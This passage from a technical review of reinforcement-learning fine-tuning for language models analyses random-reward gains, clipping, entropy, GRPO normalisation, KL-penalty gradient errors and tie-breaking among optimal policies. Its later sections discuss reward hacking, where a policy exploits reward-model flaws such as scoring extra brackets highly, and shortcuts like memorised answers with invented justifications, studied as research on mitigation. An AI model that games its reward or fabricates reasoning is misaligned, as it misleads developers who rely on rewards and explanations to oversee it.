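The argument requires the clipped tokens to be more surprising than average. Park and colleagues stress that this isn't true of every distribution. It holds for pretrained language models because they put most of their probability on a few tokens. In a nearly uniform distribution, no token is much more surprising than the rest, so the signs could be positive or negative.

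Park and colleagues then trained models on mathematics with real rewards. By changing the two clipping limits, they could raise or lower entropy and prevent its collapse. The models also became more likely to find a right answer within several attempts.

The two effects needn't cancel under the usual symmetric range. The ratio reaches 1.2 when the log-probability rises by 0.18, but it reaches 0.8 only when the log-probability falls by 0.22. Upward moves therefore hit their limit slightly sooner, which may be one reason entropy fell in the clipped random-reward runs described below.

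### Large gains from coin flips

The dispute over random rewards began with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), and the gains largely vanished on the AIME 2025 competition problems.

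Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias in GRPO that amplifies whatever the model already prefers. They trace the bias to the upper clip, which allows larger increases in probability for tokens that are already likely. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math often wrote solutions in the style of Python code without running it, and for this model that style was associated with higher accuracy. Random rewards made the style more common.

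*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restates the clipping argument with numbers. Averaged over random advantages, a token is pushed up when its ratio is below the clipping range, pushed down when it's above, and not pushed in between. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only be pushed up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can be pushed back from both. But the 0.85 token is pushed up only after its probability has dropped below 0.68, so the push only reverses earlier drops and can't do much in a run where ratios rarely leave the range.

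Wu and colleagues' main claim is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data already included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

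They also built a test that no model could have memorised, made of randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. For each length, they trained on 700 problems and kept 300 for validation. Models would almost never match long decimals exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

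The audit is convincing evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains, because it both removed the leak and changed the kind of problem. A better solution style can't help much with a long sum, so Shao and colleagues' explanation would also predict a small gain there.

Part of the 21.4-point gain may reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind, including Shao and colleagues', compared their trained models with baselines that were too weak. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. Much of the apparent gain from fine-tuning only raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the original model's score in the best of these formats.

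Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blamed the training algorithms for the effects of random rewards. In their experiments, random rewards left performance flat under RLOO and REBEL, two simpler methods, but raised or lowered it considerably under PPO and GRPO. They also tested a bandit problem without a language model, where GRPO drifted towards the choices that were more likely at the start and the plain policy gradient did not. This is good evidence of a bias in the algorithm, because a bandit has no test set to memorise and no answer format to learn. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blamed flaws in evaluation.

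### Turning clipping off

If the upper clip caused the gains, they should disappear without it. Chen and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, with coin-flip rewards, 16 responses per prompt, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and no KL penalty. They did several runs with a clipping range of 0.2 and several with no clipping.

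Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. With tighter clipping ranges of 0.15 and 0.1, some runs failed to improve, while the successful ones all ended at around 70%, whatever the range. Entropy, by contrast, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

These runs show that gains are possible without clipping, but they don't rule out that clipping contributed to Shao and colleagues' result, because the prompts differed. Only Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, and Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to such instructions.

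Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping is too weak to matter. With values from their training run, they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. But under random rewards the unclipped part has no preferred direction, so its total over $n$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, while the total of a correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to $n$. If the correction were one seventeenth as large at each step, the two totals would be equal after about 290 steps. The runs without clipping are much better evidence on whether clipping matters than this comparison is.

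Another proposed explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones do not. Without clipping, a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150. With clipping, it improved without collapsing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make similar gains. When the 7B model trained on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

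Their mathematical model, which calculates how much credit random rewards take away from correct responses, doesn't explain this pattern. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct. True rewards, measured relative to the group mean, would give the correct responses a total credit of $12 \times (1 - 0.75) = 3$. According to their formula, random rewards take away 3 on average, leaving no net credit. With 8 correct responses, both figures are 4, and the two amounts cancel at every other level of skill too. The spread around the average loss shrinks as the share of correct responses rises above half, which could explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

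The evidence against contamination is also less clear than Chen and colleagues suggest. QwQ-32B, another model that improved, comes from the same team as Qwen2.5-Math. In the main text, Chen and colleagues describe both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama model as contaminated on MATH-500, but in the appendix they say that nobody has reported contamination in the Llama and QwQ families.

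In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training on incorrect rewards, the model became more confident in the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became less confident in the answers and also worse at predicting the text. Copying the activity of certain layers from the fine-tuned Qwen model into the original recovered much of the gain from training. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons could also raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems.

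This supports retrieval of memorised answers as a mechanism, with two reservations. First, Yan and colleagues treated problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any problem it had learned to solve. Second, incorrect rewards, unlike random ones, carry information about the responses, so the changes in confidence can't be attributed to the optimiser. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, on the same problems under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues think it had learned a better format for its solutions.

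*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Mirage or Method?* finds that these surprising results depend on whether the model could do the task before fine-tuning, as measured by its success within several attempts. This finding is equally consistent with memorisation, a preferred solution style and a poor starting format, because in all three the model already has the ability and training only has to bring it out.

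### Why entropy changes when the average log-odds do not

The first-order formula can't explain why entropy rose in the runs without clipping. Chen and colleagues explain the rise using second-order terms in the step size, and two possible answers are enough to illustrate this.

Suppose a policy gives the first of two answers with probability 0.5, so its log-odds are 0. A random update moves the log-odds up or down by 1 with equal chance. Either way, the likelier answer then has probability 0.73, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. If the policy instead starts at 0.95, its log-odds are 2.94 and its entropy is 0.20. Moving up by 1 lowers the entropy to 0.09, but moving down by 1 raises it to 0.38. The average is 0.24, so expected entropy rises even though the average log-odds haven't changed.

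For GRPO, let $\beta$ be the probability of the first answer, $G$ the group size, and $S$ the sum of the advantages of the responses that gave this answer. All advantages in a group sum to zero, so the responses with the other answer have a total of $-S$. Under the update that Chen and colleagues analyse, the log-odds change by

$$\delta = \frac{\eta\,S}{G\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

With coin-flip rewards, $\delta$ averages zero, and its mean square is

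$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{\eta^2\,(1 - 2^{1-G})}{G\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

The term $2^{1-G}$ is the chance that all the coin flips agree, which makes every advantage zero. The second derivative of entropy with respect to the log-odds is $-\beta(1-\beta)\,\Phi$, where

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

Half the second derivative times the mean square gives the expected change:

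$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\,\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2.$$

This matches the appendix of Chen and colleagues' paper. The version in their main text lacks the 2 in the denominator.

$\Phi$ is positive when $\beta$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy falls on average for a fairly balanced policy and rises for a more skewed one. $\Phi$ equals 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about −1.65 at $\beta = 0.95$. These thresholds come from the shape of the entropy curve, not from GRPO, so any small random update that leaves the average log-odds unchanged gives the same thresholds.

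Clipping pushes unlikely tokens in a particular direction on average, which makes it an implicit term. Without clipping, the log-odds in this model get no average push. The second-order effect comes only from noise passing through a curved function, so there is no implicit objective that favours high entropy.

The same calculation gives the expected change in the probability of the first answer:

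$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\beta] \approx \frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\,(1-2\beta)\,\eta^2.$$

This pulls $\beta$ towards 0.5. If the first answer is correct and the policy already gives it more than half the time, unclipped random rewards make the policy slightly less accurate on average. So in the two-answer model, the second-order effect can't explain why a strong model would improve.

Chen and colleagues estimated $\Phi$ for each of 500 training prompts, using 64 sampled responses per prompt, to connect the theory with their runs. The estimate was negative for 358 prompts, which agrees with the rise in entropy without clipping. It is rough, because the exact formula sums over every possible response and 64 samples cover a tiny fraction of them.

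### A step size in the wrong place

The $\eta$ in these formulas multiplies advantages in the exponent, so it acts directly on log-probabilities. For its value, Chen and colleagues use $5\times10^{-7}$, the learning rate for the model's parameters. These are different quantities, because small changes to many parameters can add up to a larger change in one token's log-probability.

With $\eta = 5\times10^{-7}$ and groups of 16, the factor in front of $\Phi$ is about $8\times10^{-15}$. At $\beta = 0.95$, a million updates would raise entropy by about 0.00000001. $\Phi$ can be far more negative for a full vocabulary. But even at −2.23 million, the most extreme value Chen and colleagues consider, a thousand updates would raise entropy by less than 0.00002, which is too small to see in a plot of the run.

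Their clipping figures also suggest larger changes. In their one-token model with this $\eta$, a ratio can exceed 1.2 only if the token's old probability was below about 1.4 in a million. Clipping affected about one token in a thousand, so about one in every thousand sampled tokens would have had to be that rare.

The calculation of the clipping correction is also sensitive to the assumed minimum token probability. The factor of 17 is based on a minimum of one in a million. The later entropy calculation in the same paper uses one in ten million, which would reduce the guaranteed factor to about 0.002. The entropy calculation also puts the average ratio of clipped tokens at about 11, but the assumptions behind the factor of 17 allow no ratio above 1.65.

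None of this affects the sign of the second-order effect, which is the same for any small $\eta$. But it does mean the calculations can't show how large the effect was or whether it outweighed clipping. Comparing the log-probabilities of a fixed set of responses before and after one update would give a realistic value of $\eta$.

Differences in step size also make the random-reward studies hard to compare. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a fifth of Shao and colleagues' rate. If changes in log-probability shrink in proportion, the second-order effect per update is 25 times smaller. Oertell and colleagues also used batches half as large, a different training set and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

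### Entropy is a poor guide to accuracy

Cui and co-authors fitted the curve $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$ to many training runs, where $R$ is performance, $H$ is entropy and $a$ is positive. The fit suggests that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Chen and colleagues' runs on AIME problems don't follow this pattern. With clipping, entropy fell without a clear gain in accuracy, and in one run without clipping, both rose.

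*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared training methods that use real rewards and found that, across methods and benchmarks, the ranking by accuracy didn't follow the ranking by entropy. A method called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500, while the best method reached 77.2%.

One of the 7-billion-parameter models in that comparison failed, and other measurements made the failure obvious. Its accuracy dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every response scored zero, most groups gave no learning signal.

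## Biases that remain at any step size

Some biases do not shrink with the step size, though their symptoms resemble those of clipping, which stops acting once the steps are small enough. Responses can grow longer, or the model can stay close to where it started, because of how the developer coded the loss, or because many policies earn the same reward and training ends at one of them. Both kinds of bias would appear even under exact gradient flow.

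### Dividing by response length

The GRPO example in the first section left out the averaging over response length. GRPO sums the terms for a response's tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Suppose two of the wrong answers in that group, each with an advantage of −0.58, have 100 and 1,000 tokens. Each token then gets a weight of −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one, so the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty per token. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

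Dividing by length can even make a long wrong answer more likely. For example, a policy might have three possible responses, each with its own logit: a right answer of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.2, and two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens with probability 0.4 each. Without the division, exact updates lower the logits of both wrong answers at the same rate. Dividing by length lowers the short wrong answer's logit so much that the long one's rises at first, about two thirds as fast as the right answer's.

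Before the division by reward spread, the average update in a large group is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r}{|y|}\Big] - J\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big],$$

where $|y|$ is the response length. The first part is a gradient. The second generally fails the symmetry check, because $J$ also changes with the parameters. So dividing by length creates a bias but no implicit objective, and the step size appears nowhere in the formula.

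Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by response length and by reward spread. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each method. Responses grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on benchmarks were also much shorter, and overall accuracy was similar. These runs suggest that some of the growth in response length, which researchers had often read as a sign of developing reasoning, was an artefact of the loss.

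Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, we can't tell from the comparison which one caused the growth. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones, which suggests that the growth comes from the wrong answers. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average while right ones stayed at 212. That check used only 100 problems, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the earlier result.

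The bias is also older than GRPO. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they list. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so the division is harmless.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO's other division has an objective, which the first section gave for large groups as $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, by Davis and Recht, derives such objectives for a family of algorithms with 0-or-1 rewards. If an algorithm multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ by $b$ for a right response and by $a$ for a wrong one, right responses contribute $b\nabla p$ on average and wrong ones contribute $-a\nabla p$, because their total probability is $1-p$. The average update is therefore $(b-a)\nabla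 p$.

The weights may depend on how many other responses in the group are right. Averaging over that number turns $b-a$ into a function of $p$, and the algorithm maximises $h(p)$, the integral of this function. Training only on the average of the correct responses makes $h(p)$ nearly $\log p$, and dividing by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation makes it nearly the log-odds.

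For GRPO, suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are right. The rewards then have standard deviation $s_k = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}(1-\frac{k}{G})}$, and the update works out as $s_k$ times the difference between the average $\nabla\log\pi$ of the right responses and that of the wrong ones. This difference averages $\nabla p/p + \nabla p/(1-p)$, so

$$h'(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_k]}{p(1-p)}.$$

In a very large group, $s_k$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the arcsine. Smaller groups weaken the effect considerably:

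| Group size | Weight at $p = 0.05$ | Weight at $p = 0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 3.27 | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 4.34 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Very large | 4.59 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

With groups of four, GRPO comes close to maximising the plain success rate. The difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues describe appears mainly in larger groups.

These weights multiply $\nabla p$, which is small when a prompt is very easy or very hard. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, therefore compare the total weight that a prompt's right responses receive. In a large group this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO. At a success rate of 5%, GRPO gives a prompt 44% of the weight of one at 50%, and Dr. GRPO gives it 19%. Both methods favour prompts of medium difficulty, but GRPO does so less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide,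 recommends Dr. GRPO when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates. By this measure, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't cause that on its own unless easy prompts greatly outnumber the others.

For a single prompt, exact gradient flow follows the same path under every increasing $h$, only at a different speed, because $\nabla h(p)$ is a positive multiple of $\nabla p$. The choice of $h$ matters when improving on one prompt limits improvement on another. If a model could raise its success rate either from 5% to 20% on a hard prompt or from 50% to 68% on a medium one, the plain objective would favour the medium prompt and the arcsine objective would favour the hard one.

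Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any transform to plain $p$ and expect the best choice to vary by task. Decugis and colleagues tested many weightings on competitive programming problems and found that focusing on hard prompts makes updates more informative but noisier. Their method changes the weighting during training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached its best first-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weighting.

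They also treat the balance between reinforcing successes and suppressing failures as a separate choice, and report that it strongly affects entropy. But on average only $b - a$ matters, so changing the balance can only change the difficulty weighting. Any other effect must come from sampling, finite steps, clipping or the optimiser.

### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

The code for the KL penalty can go wrong in a less visible way. The penalty is $\beta$ times

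$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Programs estimate it from samples. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the usual estimates are

$$K_1 = -\log w, \qquad K_2 = \frac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad K_3 = w - 1 - \log w.$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both have the right average value, and $K_3$ is usually less noisy. GRPO adds $K_3$ to its loss and computes the gradient by automatic differentiation.

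*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating a sampled estimate of the KL penalty can give the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each response and which responses the policy produces, but automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and misses the second effect. For $K_1$, the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. For $K_3$, it is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. $K_2$ gives the right gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

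The difference can be large. Suppose the reference model for the two-answer policy gives each answer half the time. The table shows how strongly each version pulls the policy's logit back towards the reference when $\beta = 1$.

| Probability of the right answer | Correct gradient, also $K_2$ | $K_1$ in the loss | $K_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.400 |
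| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.490 |

When the policy is near the reference, $K_3$ pulls it back with almost the correct strength, but when the policy's probability of giving the right answer is 0.99, the pull is more than ten times too strong. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the stated objective is highest when the policy is right 99.995% of the time. Training with $K_3$ in the loss instead settles at 95.2%, however small the steps.

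For a single choice like this one, the $K_3$ loss has a clear objective, though it differs from the one the developer wrote down. For a sequence of tokens, it generally has no objective. Suppose one parameter controls the first token and another controls the second. The update to the second parameter depends on the first parameter, which determines how often the policy reaches each possible first token. But the update to the first parameter does not depend on the second, so the combined update fails the symmetry check. Even if the gradient for each token is correct, the update leaves out how earlier tokens change the contexts of later ones.

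Tang and Munos found little practical difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, where the policy stayed close to the reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two models started far apart. Training with $K_3$ in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradients steadily reduced the divergence.

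*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) also compared putting the KL estimate in the reward with putting it in the loss. Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward, instead of adding it to the loss, gives the correct gradient for whole sequences if the policy being trained generated the responses. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training was stable with $K_1$ in the reward, often unstable with $K_1$ in the loss, and partially or completely collapsed with $K_3$ in the reward.

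Training with $K_3$ in the loss was stable but did worse than training with $K_1$ in the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, switching to $K_1$ in the reward improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on science questions outside the training subject. Llama gained more on mathematics than on science. Both versions did better with a smaller $\beta$, and $K_3$ can pull the model towards the reference much more strongly than $K_1$ at the same $\beta$, so part of the gap may reflect a stronger penalty. Comparing runs that end equally far from the reference would settle this.

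$K_3$ isn't always stable either. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), rare spikes in $K_3$ derailed the training of models that don't write strictly from left to right, while $K_2$ stayed smooth. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix in the training library verl that reports the value of $K_3$ but uses the gradient of $K_2$.

### Which perfect policy does training reach?

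Even a correctly coded loss can fail to determine which policy training produces. If two different responses both end in the correct answer, 408, any mixture of them earns the full reward. Training ends at one of these mixtures, even though the stated objective doesn't rank them.

Suppose a policy has two right responses, A and B, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.7. If each response has its own logit, gradient flow raises A's logit twice as fast as B's at first, because A is twice as likely. This makes A even more likely relative to B, which increases the ratio between the two rates. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, A has a probability of about 0.925 and B about 0.065, so the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 2 to about 14. If the flow ran forever, A's probability would approach 1.

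The natural policy gradient raises both logits at the same rate and keeps the ratio at 2 to 1. Both methods reach a perfect reward, and neither result depends on the step size. The results differ because the methods measure distance between policies differently. Exact GRPO updates on this single prompt would reach the same final policy as gradient flow, since dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards only changes the speed.

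This bias is weaker than an objective because it only selects among policies with equal reward. It can affect how quickly training reaches its final reward, but it doesn't lower that reward, whereas a KL penalty in the loss sacrifices some reward to keep the policy near the reference.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes a general rule for such ties. It argues that, among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning (training on the policy's own current responses) favours those closest in KL divergence to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can end much further away because it copies whatever answers the dataset contains. The paper's theory treats reinforcement learning as repeatedly keeping the policy's correct responses and then fitting the policy to them. If the policy can represent any distribution, this removes the wrong responses and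 leaves the right ones in their original proportions.

In the example, that means a ratio of 2 to 1, which gives the closest perfect policy, with a KL divergence from the start of $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$. The divergence is 1.61 if A gets all the probability and 2.30 if B does. The natural policy gradient therefore follows the rule exactly. Ordinary gradient flow with one logit per response does not, because it approaches the policy that gives A all the probability. That policy is still closer to the start than the one reached by supervised training on a dataset that contains only B.

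The experiments in *RL's Razor* fit this weaker reading. Language models and a robot-control model forgot less of their earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning that taught the new task equally well. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much they forgot. In a small digit-labelling task with many acceptable answers, the researchers also computed which fully correct labelling was closest to the starting model, and trained a model on it with supervision. That model forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So staying close to the starting model seems to protect old abilities, and reinforcement learning stays close, though not as close as possible.

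Different ways of reaching an answer can earn different expected rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO, although it rewards only final answers, favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. This difference in reward disappears for any shortcut that always works, such as a memorised answer with an invented justification. Whether training favours the shortcut or sound reasoning then depends on the starting model and the parameterisation.

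### When a tiny reward breaks a tie

Ties make the best policy very sensitive to the reward. If response B earns an extra 0.001, the highest achievable reward rises by only 0.001, but always giving B becomes the only optimal policy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies the general case, where a small change in the reward can completely change the best policy while changing its value only slightly.

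Xu uses the result to explain why models rewarded only for correct answers may ignore formatting instructions or invent their reasoning. Xu also uses it to explain why small bonuses can fix such problems, since they let a developer deliberately break ties between equally rewarded responses. Much of the supporting evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments.

The theory describes fully optimised policies, but real training stops earlier, so it matters how fast a policy reacts to a small difference in reward. GRPO makes this reaction very fast because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four responses in a group are right and one earns a bonus of 0.01, perhaps for being short. Without the division, the advantages are 0.0075 and −0.0025. With it, they are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the other three responses had been wrong.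 On prompts that the policy already solves, a negligible bonus therefore affects the update as much as correctness would.

Xu proves that adding an entropy bonus to the objective removes the jump but makes the policy more random. A correctly coded KL penalty also smooths the jump. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a bonus of $\delta$ for B multiplies the ratio of B to A by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio rises by about 11%. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value Tang and Munos use in their mathematics runs, it rises about 22,000-fold, which brings back the jump.

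## Whether penalising the gradient norm reduces reward hacking

Policies that earn the same reward can differ in how steeply the reward falls when their parameters change slightly. Plain gradient descent implicitly penalises the gradient norm, which favours flatter policies, those whose reward falls less steeply. In supervised learning, flat solutions often do better on new data. For reward-based fine-tuning, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model tends to be more accurate where the expected reward is flat, and that penalising the gradient norm should therefore reduce reward hacking.

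### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses. It gives each response a score $r$ and predicts that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average negative log of the probability the reward model gave to the choices people made. Ackermann and colleagues want to raise the reward while keeping this loss low on the policy's own responses. Measuring the loss there would take new human comparisons throughout training, so they penalise the gradient norm instead and argue in three steps that this has a similar effect.

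They first claim that the penalty favours flat maxima. The gradient is zero at every maximum, but it grows quickly with distance from a sharp one, so the penalty makes sharp maxima harder to approach.

A flat maximum should then make sharp pairs rare. A sharp pair is two responses within a distance $\delta$ of each other whose rewards differ by more than $K$. The proof assumes a Gaussian policy, where each response is a list of numbers made up of a mean, which the parameters control, and random noise $Z$ of fixed spread. Small parameter changes shift the mean, so flatness in the parameters becomes flatness around the mean response. If the reward's slope changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, a sharp pair needs at least one response further than $r_0$ from the mean:

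$$P(\text{sharp pair}) \le 2\,P(\|Z\| > r_0), \qquad r_0 = \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\Big), \qquad G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the largest drop in expected reward that moving the mean by up to $D$ can cause. A flatter maximum has a smaller $\hat L$, which makes $r_0$ larger and sharp pairs rarer.

Finally, sharp pairs are a sign of error if the true reward is smooth. Suppose it changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, so that two responses within $\delta$ of each other differ by at most $M\delta$. If $K$ is larger than that,

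$$\text{excess Bradley-Terry loss} \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(M\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

For example, suppose similar responses differ by at most 0.5 in true reward, but in some pairs the reward model scores one response 2 higher because it has extra brackets. People would prefer the bracketed response at most 62% of the time, but the model predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of all sampled pairs are like this, the loss is at least 0.013 higher than it would be under the true reward.

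### Where language models don't fit

Language models write sequences of tokens, so their responses have no mean and no Gaussian noise around it. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two responses. "408" and "409" differ by one character, but only 408 is the correct answer to 17 × 24, so the true reward isn't smooth if distance is the number of edited characters. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in meaning instead, perhaps with the model's internal representations. They concede that even then, the true reward in a reasoning task might jump between the one exact answer and all others.

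The last inequality shows that sharp pairs imply error, but a reward model without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives every response the same score has no sharp pairs, yet it doesn't rank good responses above bad ones.

Images suit the argument better because pixel values are continuous. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model and used two others as proxies for human preference. The sharper the training reward was around the generated images, the lower the other two models scored them, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. The measurements follow a training run over time, so a shared trend could inflate these correlations. But Kim and Sim also changed the training itself, using the lowest reward near each image or near the current parameters, and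 they report that each change reduced reward hacking on its own.

### Resetting the reference model

Reference resets periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. The idea comes from ProRL, a 2025 training method that resets the reference when progress stalls so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the reward. Ackermann and colleagues instead think resets help because, if training continues after the reward levels off, the implicit penalty has time to move the policy to a flatter region, and the next round starts from there.

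They tested this on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task, and measured the true reward with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In a run with the model Pythia 1B, the gradient norm spiked after each reset and fell once the reward levelled off. The sharpness and the Bradley-Terry loss fell with it.

The gradient norm's rise and fall is weak evidence for an implicit penalty. Under gradient flow, the objective rises at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm, so even without a penalty the norm must be large when the objective rises quickly and small when it levels off. The falling Bradley-Terry loss is more informative, because a reward model need not become more accurate when the reward stops rising.

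Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made little difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with).

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better than weaker KL penalties, including one that weakened on the matching schedule. A weaker penalty therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains, although in theory it should have the same effect as resets. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ at its optimum, so $k$ rounds should end where a single round with penalty $\beta/k$ would.

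This comparison assumes that the KL penalty has the right gradient. The runs used the standard penalty from the training library TRL in the loss. If this was the estimator $K_3$, as is usual for GRPO, it pulls the policy back too strongly when the policy is far from the reference. Resets could then help by keeping the policy close to the reference, even without penalising the gradient norm. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that the gap between resets and the schedule could arise because a reset holds the policy near the good region it has just found.

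The claim about resets became more cautious between versions. The February 2026 version, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says in its abstract that resets "implicitly use GR" (gradient regularisation). The version published at ICML replaces "Prevents" in the title with "Mitigates". Its abstract says only that resets were found empirically to reach flatter regions with more accurate rewards, though the main text still credits the implicit penalty.

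### Adding the penalty explicitly

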